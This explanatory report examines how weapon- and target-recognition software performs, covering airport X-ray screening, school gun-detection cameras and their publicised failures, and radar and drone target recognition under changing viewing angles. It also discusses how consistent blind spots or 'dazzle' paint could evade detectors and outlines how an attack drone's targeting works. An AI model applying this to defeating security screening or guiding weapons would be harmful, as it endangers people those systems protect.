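Throughput is the simplest part of the case. In the example, alarm-only viewing reduces the number of images people must view by 95%, but the queue does not move 20 times faster, because passengers still have to unload their bags and walk through a body scanner. SeeTrue reported "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency" at airports using its software in this way, but gave no figures and did not say whether detection changed. A checkpoint could make such gains while missing more weapons, because a missed weapon does not slow the queue.

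Suppliers also promise consistency. Software does not get tired, and its detection rate does not depend on who is on shift. This is an advantage, because Schwaninger's tests found large differences between people. But software can also repeat the same mistake. If it misses a knife at a certain angle on one scanner, it may miss it on every scanner running that version. A smuggler who discovered the angle could use it repeatedly, without the risk that an observant screener might look at the image.

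An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose the software detects 98% of banned items in ordinary positions but only 50% of those in awkward ones, and one item in six is in an awkward position. The average is still 90%. If a screener detects 80% of the awkward items they view, alarm-only viewing would miss 60% of those items, because half never reach the screener and the screener clears a fifth of the rest. A screener who viewed every image without the software would miss 20%.

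The real difference could be smaller. If the screener detected only half of the awkward items, they would miss 50% when working unaided and 75% when viewing only the bags that the software flagged. An airport would therefore need the software's detection rate for each type of item at the angles where it is hardest to detect, and its screeners' results on the same images, before it stopped having people view unflagged bags.

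## Gun-detection cameras in American schools

Hundreds of American schools run software that searches the video from their security cameras for guns. Airports and regulators keep most of their test results secret, but a failure at a school can lead to a police report, a lawsuit or an official inquiry that shows how it happened. School security video is also more like the photographs in the Auburn experiment than X-ray images are. A student may hold a gun, or a harmless object such as a snack, at any angle to the camera.

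Publicly reported failures show how these systems fail but not how often, because they are not a fair sample. A false alarm that a reviewer cancels within a minute rarely makes the news, and neither does a gun that a student carries past a camera and never fires.

### From the camera to the police

Two of the main suppliers are Omnilert, based in Virginia, and ZeroEyes, based in Pennsylvania. Omnilert's software runs in more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). This kind of software labels the objects in each video frame and sends the image to a person when it finds a possible gun.

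ZeroEyes sends images to its own operations centre, where former soldiers and police officers check them. If they judge the threat to be real, they alert the school and the police. ZeroEyes (2026) advertises that the alert can go out within 3 to 5 seconds of detection.

Omnilert's process involves more people. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold and pass it to the school's security staff, who decide whether to involve the police. The system can also notify police officers directly. Arrangements differ between districts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that a district's own safety staff typically check the alerts, and that some suppliers charge extra for monitoring.

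ZeroEyes uses alarm-only viewing, as some airports do. The company told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so its reviewers cannot notice a gun the software misses.

The software also cannot find a gun under a jacket or in a backpack. A ZeroEyes executive acknowledged this in FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, adding that attackers usually have their guns out as they enter a building.

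### Nashville: was the gun in view?

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired 10 shots within 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running at the school but did not detect his gun, so no reviewer received an image and nobody received an alert.

The company and the school district have given different explanations for why the software did not detect the gun. Even a perfect detector would have missed it if it never appeared in the video, but if it appeared too small or at too awkward an angle, the software failed to recognise it.

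Omnilert gave its fullest account in a 2026 statement to WPLN News. It said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. As far as the company knew, the student had kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, had already said that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized", as quoted in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

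However, a district spokesman said that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a complaint described by NewsChannel 5. That suggests the gun was in the picture but too far away to recognise. In a statement to Musa, quoted in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the spokesman blamed the shooter's "position and location relative to our cameras", which fits either explanation.

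Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later produced alerts when police officers drew their guns. This is good evidence that the software was working, but it does not show that the software would have recognised a handgun where the student stood. Both sides have an interest in their version, since the district chose the cameras and Omnilert is being sued. Omnilert's account is more specific and probably right, and a court could check it by looking for the gun in the footage.

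Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, filed that lawsuit in May 2026 against Omnilert and the company that installed the system. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* quotes the complaint as alleging that Omnilert knew, or should have known, of limits involving camera placement and angle, distance, lighting and visibility. The complaint also alleges that after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts.

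Detecting the gun might not have prevented the shooting. Fraser told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after it detects a weapon, and this gunman needed only 17 seconds. An alert could still have shown the police where he was.

The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, which can detect hidden weapons. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old in March 2026 after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack, where a security camera could not have seen it.

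### Baltimore County: a cancelled alert that still brought the police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The image showed Allen holding an "unidentified item" near his hip, at a slight angle and sticking out slightly past his fingers. The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, rather than the bag itself. Omnilert gave a slightly different explanation, quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, blaming the lighting, the bag's colours and "the way it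 was being held".

School officials gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a state school-safety official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

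The students later sued, and *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account. Eight officers ran towards the group, several with guns drawn. They made Allen and three friends kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. Staff had issued the cancellation about 17 minutes before the officers arrived, but the officers had not seen it.

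The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

According to the Maryland Center for School Safety, districts send alerts to several people for redundancy. This makes sense for a real gun, since one person may not be looking at their phone. But it makes a cancellation harder to deliver, because every recipient who might act on the alert has to see it. If each of 15 people independently had a 5% chance of overlooking the cancellation, the chance that at least one would overlook it is

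$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

The 5% figure is invented, and most recipients would not call the police. Still, the district could have avoided the problem by holding the alert until its safety staff had checked it. At Kenwood, this would have taken about two minutes, which is a dangerous delay if someone is shooting.

The inspector general recommended that the district train senior staff and police twice a year and reconsider how many people receive alerts. Another recommendation was that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on, but it provided no attendance records. It accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

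Investigators also considered complaints that the software targets students of colour. Allen and his friends are Black. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race or gender. This reasoning is weak, because a program can make more mistakes with one racial group without using race as an input. Testing for bias would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

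### Florida: a reviewer who let the alert through

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The boy was wearing camouflage and, according to a police report obtained by WKMG (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025), was holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

ZeroEyes' staff are supposed to confirm each detection before alerting anyone. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, concludes that this check apparently failed. The police were told of a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon pointed down the hallway, and the school went into lockdown. According to an extract from The Washington Post in Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, an officer searched classrooms but could not find the man, and dispatchers then told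 the officer that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument.

At Kenwood, a correct decision did not reach the people who needed it. In Florida, the first reviewer was wrong, but the correction reached the officer because it came through the dispatchers.

The software and the reviewer probably erred for similar reasons, since a clarinet is a long dark tube and the boy held it like a rifle. His clothing may have contributed. The alert to the police described the middle-school student as a man, so someone may already have been picturing an intruder.

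Both false alarms involved the way someone held an object, but viewing angle may not have been the cause. The public accounts don't mention anyone testing the same software on other frames that show the bag or the clarinet from different angles.

### Is a false alert a failure?

The Baltimore Banner reported that after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert and the school district said the technology had worked as intended. Earlier that year, Fraser had told Musa that the software was designed to send a picture and a short video to a person who verifies whether the threat is real, so on this view a false alert only prompts someone to check.

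This defence has some merit, because a false alarm cancelled within two minutes does little harm. The staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert did what the design required. But the alert had already reached people who could send the police, and the cancellation came in a form that was easy to miss. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), Omnilert's reviewers had also looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake.

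An alert that reaches the police within 3 to 5 seconds leaves a reviewer little time to check the image. People took about two seconds on each object in Ollikka and Abbas's experiment, even though the objects were shown singly and without clutter, and a distant figure in a hallway is harder to judge. The short review matters less if the police also receive the image and someone keeps examining it while officers are on their way, as the Florida dispatchers did.

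### What the accuracy figures leave out

The best public figure comes from the inspector general's investigation, which found that Omnilert's software had sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Anyone who treated an alert as proof of a dangerous gun would nearly always have been wrong. The alerts that didn't require a call were not necessarily all mistakes, though, since some could have shown a toy gun or a police officer's own weapon.

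Even 10,000 alerts across the district's 9,500 cameras would be only about one per camera over more than two years. Guns in schools are so rare that most alerts can be false even when each camera rarely makes a mistake.

According to the complaint, the software flagged the chip bag with 90% confidence. If that score were well calibrated, nine out of ten alerts at that level would show a gun. This is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's figure, unless most alerts had much lower scores or showed guns that did not require a police response. Until Omnilert publishes results for each confidence level, staff should not treat the score as the probability of a gun.

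None of these figures measures how many guns the software misses. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number it missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well scientifically but that their success in the real world is still unknown. A district could measure the detection rate on its own cameras by having people carry replica guns past them at different distances and angles, when no students are present, and counting how many the software flags.

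The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon-detection systems reduce incidents. Seven Maryland districts nevertheless reported that their schools had become safer, and some cited fewer weapons. Those reports cover metal detectors as well as cameras, so they are weak evidence that image recognition made schools safer. The centre was due to publish a final report, including evaluations of how well the technologies work, by 1 December 2026.

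### Lawsuits and proposed laws in 2026

Some state legislators want more detection equipment in schools before these questions are answered. By March 2026, according to Blad, the Georgia House of Representatives had passed a bill requiring weapons detection at public schools, and legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills. Georgia's bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors instead of AI. No federal agency tracks how many schools use AI detection.

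Other kinds of sensor also raise false alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off its system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The system used Wi-Fi signals, so a camera's viewing angle could not have caused those errors.

The Kenwood students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, describes the case as a test of whether suppliers are liable for false alarms. The students want damages and a court order, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The order would bar the county and its schools from using this or comparable software until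 they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

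## Viewing angle in military target recognition: an Air Force test and a radar benchmark

In December 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental target recognition program that was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Its developers had trained it on images taken at a slant and then tested it on images taken from nearly overhead. The Air Force published no data from this test. Better evidence comes from researchers who have used public collections of radar images to measure how far accuracy falls when the viewing angle changes.

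### The missile test

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an Air Force targeting program that first received data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The program then received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried that the program was "confidently wrong", since it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

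A well-calibrated program with that confidence would have been right about 90% of the time, so this one was overconfident by 65 percentage points. Suppose that 90% was its average confidence over all answers. Even if it had been 100% confident in every right answer, its average confidence $c$ in the wrong ones would have been high:

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times c = 0.90, \qquad c \approx 0.87$$

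In the Auburn experiment, the median confidence of wrong answers was 0.21, so a confidence cutoff would have removed many of them. A cutoff chosen in advance would probably have helped much less here.

Overconfidence also distorts decisions that draw on other evidence. Suppose a commander requires 98% certainty before a strike and has an intercepted radio message that is ten times as likely if the program is right as if it is wrong. Taken at face value, the program's 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. The message raises them to 90 to 1, or about 99%, so the commander would approve the strike. If the program is really right 25% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 3 and rise only to 10 to 3, or about 77%, so nearly one in four such strikes would hit the wrong target.

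Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The gap in the data explains the program's low accuracy better than its confidence. A program with the same gap could have been right 25% of the time and reported about 25% confidence, and its operators would then have known to check for themselves. But developers usually need labelled images from the new angle to correct a model's confidence there, and they could also train the model on any such images they had.

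### How much of the failure was due to angle

Simpson gave these figures in a talk and did not say how many images there were or what counted as a correct answer. A score of 25% would be worse than guessing if the program only had to decide whether a missile was present and half the images contained one, but five times as accurate as guessing if it had to choose among 20 types of missile.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One called the change "a subtle tweak". The number of missiles alone could have had a large effect on the score. If a program finds each missile 70% of the time, and testers count an image as correct only when it finds all of them, it will score about 24% ($0.7^4$) on images with four missiles, even if the angle stays the same. To measure the angle's effect, the developers would have had to change only the angle.

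Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described only data from a different sensor. The test is a good example of a program failing on unfamiliar data without its confidence score indicating a problem, but it cannot show how much a change in viewing angle reduces accuracy.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from other vantage points, distances or conditions. Developers of driverless cars can collect more images, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Armed forces may also have plenty of overhead images but few from other angles, because the other views had no use on the battlefield. In Simpson's example, the overhead view was the one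 missing from the training data, so this failure may have been easier to prevent than most.

### How a radar image forms

The public research on viewing angle relies heavily on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which aircraft, drones and satellites use to make images of the ground at night and through cloud. Simpson did not say whether either Air Force sensor was a radar. SAR builds an image in three steps:

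1. The antenna sends out a radio pulse and records the echoes. An echo from a more distant point arrives later, which gives the distance. The radar can separate two points if their distances differ by at least about $c/2B$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the range of frequencies in the pulse. With a range of 1,200 megahertz, that is 12.5 centimetres.
2. The antenna moves and repeats this from many positions. Objects ahead of it return echoes at a slightly higher frequency and objects behind it at a slightly lower one, for the same reason that a passing siren changes pitch. This allows a computer to separate points that lie at the same distance.
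3. The computer combines all the pulses into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. This imaginary long antenna is the "synthetic aperture".

The brightness of each point in the image depends on how much of the signal it sends back to the antenna. On a vehicle, most of the brightness comes from a limited number of flat panels and corners. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of the field, give a standard formula for these reflections. For a flat surface of length $L$, the part that depends most sharply on heading is

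$$\frac{\sin x}{x}, \qquad x = \frac{2\pi f L}{c}\,\sin(\varphi - \bar\varphi)$$

Here $f$ is the radar's frequency and $\varphi - \bar\varphi$ is how far the surface has turned away from facing the radar. At 9.6 gigahertz, a common frequency for this work, the echo from a perfectly flat panel 2 metres long drops to zero after a turn of less than half a degree. Real panels have bends and dents, so their echoes fade less abruptly. An inside corner, where surfaces meet at right angles, can return the signal over a much wider range of angles. Bright points in the radar image therefore appear and disappear as a vehicle turns, while its appearance in photographs would change only gradually.

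The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. It affects which surfaces face the radar, how the signal bounces between the vehicle and the ground, and the length of the radar shadow, which is the dark area behind the vehicle that the signal cannot reach. On flat ground, a vehicle of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\delta$ at a depression angle $\delta$. For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, the shadow is 9.3 metres long at 15°, 2.5 metres at 45° and 1.4 metres at 60°.

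### A benchmark with a two-degree change

Most research on recognising vehicles in SAR images has used the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset, which the US military produced in the 1990s. Its usual test covers ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank, an armoured scout car and a bulldozer, seen from almost every heading in steps of about one degree. Researchers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

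This is an easy test of viewing angle. A change of two degrees lengthens the shadow of the 2.5-metre vehicle by only about a metre, and the test images show the same individual vehicles from nearly the same headings as the training images. Researchers have also had the test images for decades, so they can adjust their methods until they score well.

A network can even do well when the vehicle is hidden. In Shaya (2026), *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a standard network scored 99.1% on the full images. Shaya then blacked out the central square of every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle is closely matched between the training and test images, so a network can learn to recognise the patch of ground.

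The vehicle alone is also enough to classify the images, since a network trained and tested only on the central part of each image scored 98.5%. But a network trained on full images may not rely on the vehicle alone. Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. A score of 99% on MSTAR therefore does not show that the network would recognise the same tank in another field, let alone from another angle.

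MSTAR contains few images at steeper angles. Only three of its ten vehicles (a self-propelled howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun) appear at 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf collected results for methods trained on these three at 17°. They give average accuracies of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, though the 18 results they list average about 96% and 73%. The best method scored 91.72% at 45° and the worst 36.32%, barely better than guessing among three vehicles. Most of these methods were not neural networks, but in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), a standard network did about as well at 30°, scoring 96.35% on four vehicles.

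On MSTAR, accuracy falls slightly when the viewing angle changes by 13 degrees and sharply when it changes by 28 degrees. The test is much easier than real use, though, because it has only three vehicles, and they are as different as a howitzer and a scout car.

### Forty vehicles and larger changes of angle

In 2025 China's National University of Defense Technology released a much larger collection. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drone carrying radar recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, in five kinds of scene, including a city, a factory and woodland. The paper gives the size as 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image in two formats, so there are about 97,000 separate images.

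Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods. The table gives the best result for each ATRNet-STAR test beside the MSTAR results.

| Dataset and number of vehicle types | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 types | 17° | 15° | about 99% | 10% |
| MSTAR, 3 types | 17° | 30° | 96–98% on average | 33% |
| MSTAR, 3 types | 17° | 45° | 73–76% on average | 33% |
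| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | All four angles | The same angles | 96.4% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 30° | 63.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 45° | 45.1% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° | 60° | 21.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | Headings of 0–60° | All other headings | 29.0% | 2.5% |

Changing the viewing angle from 15° to 30° lowers accuracy by about 33 points on ATRNet-STAR, while a similar change on MSTAR barely lowers it. The number and similarity of the vehicles probably explain much of the difference. ATRNet-STAR has 13 types of car and 15 types of truck, and mistaking one type of truck for another counts as a full error. That error would matter less to a soldier deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus, so these figures may overstate how often the software would make a dangerous mistake.

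Other changes to the radar lowered scores less. When the researchers trained on one frequency band and tested on another, the best method scored 89.2%. It scored 84.6% when they changed the polarisation, the direction in which the radio waves vibrate.

Headings of 60–120° and 300–360° both border the training range, but the best score was 34.4% on the first and 46.7% on the second. A likely reason for the difference is that most vehicles look roughly the same on the left and the right, so images at 300–360° resemble mirror images of those at 0–60°. If so, developers who lack images of one side of a vehicle could get part of the benefit from images of the other.

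Networks trained at a single angle also had about a third as many training images as those trained at all four, so the table does not isolate the effect of angle. Shaya avoided this problem by giving every network 230 images of each type of vehicle and testing all 14 combinations of one, two or three training angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images at that angle.

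The size of the gap between training and test angles only partly explains the scores, which ranged from 37% to 73% at the same gap of 15°. Networks trained at 30° did well at 45° and vice versa, but none scored above 42% at 60°, a weakness that an average over all angles would hide.

When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, networks trained at one, two or three angles did about equally well, at 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Extra angles can still help in practice, because they usually bring the nearest training angle closer. But the result means that 1,000 images taken near the angle at which a drone will fly are probably more useful than the same number spread over angles it will never use.

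Shaya also tested networks whose training data covered most vehicles at the test angle but left out a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, networks recognised a vehicle 22.4% of the time when they had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. When they had such images of most other vehicles, accuracy on the missing ones fell to 9.0%, and the networks labelled most images of the missing vehicles as vehicles they had seen at that angle. An army can photograph its own tanks from every side but may have only a few views of the enemy's. If military models behave in the same way, they could mistake an enemy tank seen from above for a friendly one.

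Even these experiments do not isolate the effect of angle on the vehicle, because the ground also looks different from a new angle and may account for some of the lost accuracy. In ATRNet-STAR the background is again a strong clue. With the vehicles blacked out, a network scored 63.3% on the easy test. When the scenes changed between training and testing, a network that saw full images scored 22.8% and one that saw only the vehicles scored 30.8%, so learning the training backgrounds had reduced accuracy. A larger network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images relied on the background even more.

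### Can simulated images fill the gaps?

Armies cannot easily photograph an enemy's vehicles from every direction, so developers increasingly train on simulated images. Scalian, a French engineering company, works on this with the defence ministry. Its simulator, Salsa, traces virtual radar rays as they bounce off a 3D model of a vehicle and the ground, then adds up what returns to the antenna. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of MSTAR's ten vehicles from 720 headings at each of three depression angles, which produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

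Networks trained only on these images recognised 86% of the real MSTAR images, and 87% when the team varied the simulated ground. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) had reached almost 88% in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* by mixing images from Salsa and another simulator that makes different simplifications. Networks trained on real images score about 99%, so training on simulated images raises the error rate from about one image in a hundred to roughly one in eight.

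That comparison is unfair to simulation. The French team used a random background for each training image, so their networks could not learn which patch of the MSTAR field went with which vehicle. Their 87% may therefore measure vehicle recognition better than the 99% does. They also used ordinary 3D models from the internet, as an army might have to for an enemy vehicle.

Earlier work reported higher accuracy, but under favourable conditions. Networks trained on the simulated half of the SAMPLE dataset recognised almost 95% of the real images in it. SAMPLE covers only headings from 10° to 80°. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE's developers also modelled the exact vehicles that the radar had measured, and shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones. Accuracy dropped to 66% when the French team ran a slightly less favourable test.

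The physical details of the simulation also affect accuracy. When Camus and colleagues left out signals that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, accuracy on real images fell to 77.93%. Adding a perfectly flat ground raised it only to 79.43%, while the best rough surface raised it to 86.42%. A simulator can produce images from any angle, but if it models these reflections badly at steep angles, a network trained on those images may learn the wrong patterns.

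None of these results shows that simulated images can make up for a large change of angle. The French team simulated depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18° and tested on real images at 15°, so they measured the difference between simulated and real images at almost the same angle. A more useful experiment would train networks on simulated images of the three MSTAR vehicles at 45° and test them on the real images taken at 45°. If those networks clearly beat the 73–76% average of methods trained on real images from 17°, simulated images at the test angle would be better training data than real images taken at a very different angle.

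### The US Army's trials on drones

The US Army is moving aided target recognition onto small drones. The programme's lead told Lafontaine in August 2025 that the Army's earlier research had concentrated on ground vehicles. At that time, the Army had not yet issued the drone system to units. The move changes the viewing angle, because a camera on a vehicle usually sees a tank from the side, while one on a drone may see it from anywhere between the side and directly above.

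A drone can go through most of that range in a single approach. At a height of 120 metres, its camera views a target at a downward angle of 15° from about 450 metres away and 60° from about 70 metres. At 10 metres per second, the drone flies from the first point to the second in 38 seconds. If the software's label changes several times on the way, the operator has a reason to doubt it, but a steady label is only weak reassurance because a model can be wrong from every angle.

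In 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, tested its recognition software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it for drone missions. ExecutiveGov reports that a live flight test is planned at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and that the center is preparing for it by connecting the software to a program that coordinates groups of drones. Several drones could view a vehicle from different sides, which would help if one of them had an awkward angle, but would help less if they all ran the same model and it had not been trained on images of the vehicle from above.

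According to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics*, the center is also developing a telescope for drones to help the recognition software search at longer range. From a height of 120 metres, a drone would see a vehicle 2 kilometres away at a depression angle of only 3.4°. A model trained on closer, steeper views would also need images from this angle.

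For an exercise in late 2025, soldiers spent a week training models to recognise tanks, according to the 4th Infantry Division's commander, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. The targets were hulks, old vehicles left on the range, according to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*. The software identified the hulks as tanks and generated orders to fire. If the training and test images showed the same hulks on the same ground, the exercise had the weakness that Shaya measured in MSTAR, and the software might do much worse against a moving tank somewhere else.

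The Army's public accounts of these trials give no detection or false-alarm rates. They say the training images come from a range of environments but do not mention a range of angles. The Yuma test could help provide the missing data. If a drone circled parked vehicles at several heights, the Army could score the software separately at each heading and depression angle, then repeat the flights over different ground with vehicles the model had never seen.

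## Disguised vehicles and drone target recognition in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use recognition software in combat, which gives Russia good reason to disguise its vehicles. In late May 2026, pictures began to appear of Russian trucks painted in black and white stripes, apparently to stop Ukrainian drones from recognising them. Several experts think this could work until developers retrain the software, but neither they nor the press reports on the trucks give any measurements of how the stripes affect the drones' accuracy.

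### What the software does on an attack drone

One of the main drones in this campaign is the Hornet, an American-made aircraft with a wingspan of 2.2 metres that carries up to 4.5 kilograms of explosive and blows up on its target. The manufacturer does not publish its specifications. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, pieced them together from press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage, so the figures are approximate. An attack works roughly like this:

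1. An operator flies the drone to a search area. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, software compares the ground below with stored satellite images to work out where the drone is.
2. A detector searches the video for vehicles and shows the operator what types it has found. The operator chooses one.
3. The software locks on to the chosen vehicle, which means that it finds the same object again in each new frame.
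4. The software steers the drone into the vehicle. It can do this without a radio link, so most jammers mounted on trucks do not stop the attack.

Ukraine's defence ministry describes a more automated process, in which onboard systems take over once the drone reaches its target area and automatically mark a valid target (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026).

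Recognising a vehicle is harder than keeping a lock on it, because the software has to match the vehicle to what it learned in training, whereas keeping the lock only requires matching it to how it looked a fraction of a second earlier. Software that could not identify a vehicle might therefore still track it until the drone hits it.

### How the view changes during the approach

The Hornet usually flies along roads at heights of up to 200 metres. As with the US Army's drones, the camera's downward angle steepens as the drone approaches a target. At a height of 200 metres and a cruising speed of about 110 kilometres per hour, the angle goes from 11° at a distance of one kilometre to 45° at 200 metres in under half a minute. When the drone dives in a straight line at a parked truck, the angle stops changing, but the truck quickly grows larger in the image.

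If $L$ is the width of an object in metres and $d$ its distance, its width in the image is about

$$s = \frac{fL}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The Hornet's camera settings are not public, so this calculation uses an assumed image width of 1,280 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 30 degrees, which makes $f$ about 2,390. The table uses a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and the Hornet's reported top diving speed of 200 kilometres per hour.

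| Distance | Width in the image, from behind | Width in the image, from the side | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 12 pixels | 38 pixels | 9 seconds |
| 300 m | 20 pixels | 64 pixels | 5.4 seconds |
| 100 m | 60 pixels | 191 pixels | 1.8 seconds |
| 30 m | 199 pixels | 637 pixels | 0.5 seconds |

Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet typically locks on from 300 to 500 metres. A drone following a road sees most trucks from behind or in front, so with this camera the truck would be only 12 to 20 pixels wide when the software had to identify it. The picture gets much better as the drone approaches, but by then only a few seconds remain to correct a mistake.

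Some misses are unrelated to recognition. According to Shumlianskyi, drones sometimes locked on but missed because the software did not account for a small obstacle or could not turn the drone sharply enough.

### Striped trucks

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Russian military trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

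The modern version is meant to fool software. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect the detector's performance. Both based their comments on how such networks learn, and neither reported testing the paint against the drones' software.

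Some Ukrainian experts disagree, according to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. They argue that dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships but makes almost no sense against machine vision, which works on different principles. This is a good reason to doubt that the paint will work as it did in 1917. But it doesn't affect Humphreys's argument, which depends only on the trucks looking unlike the training images.

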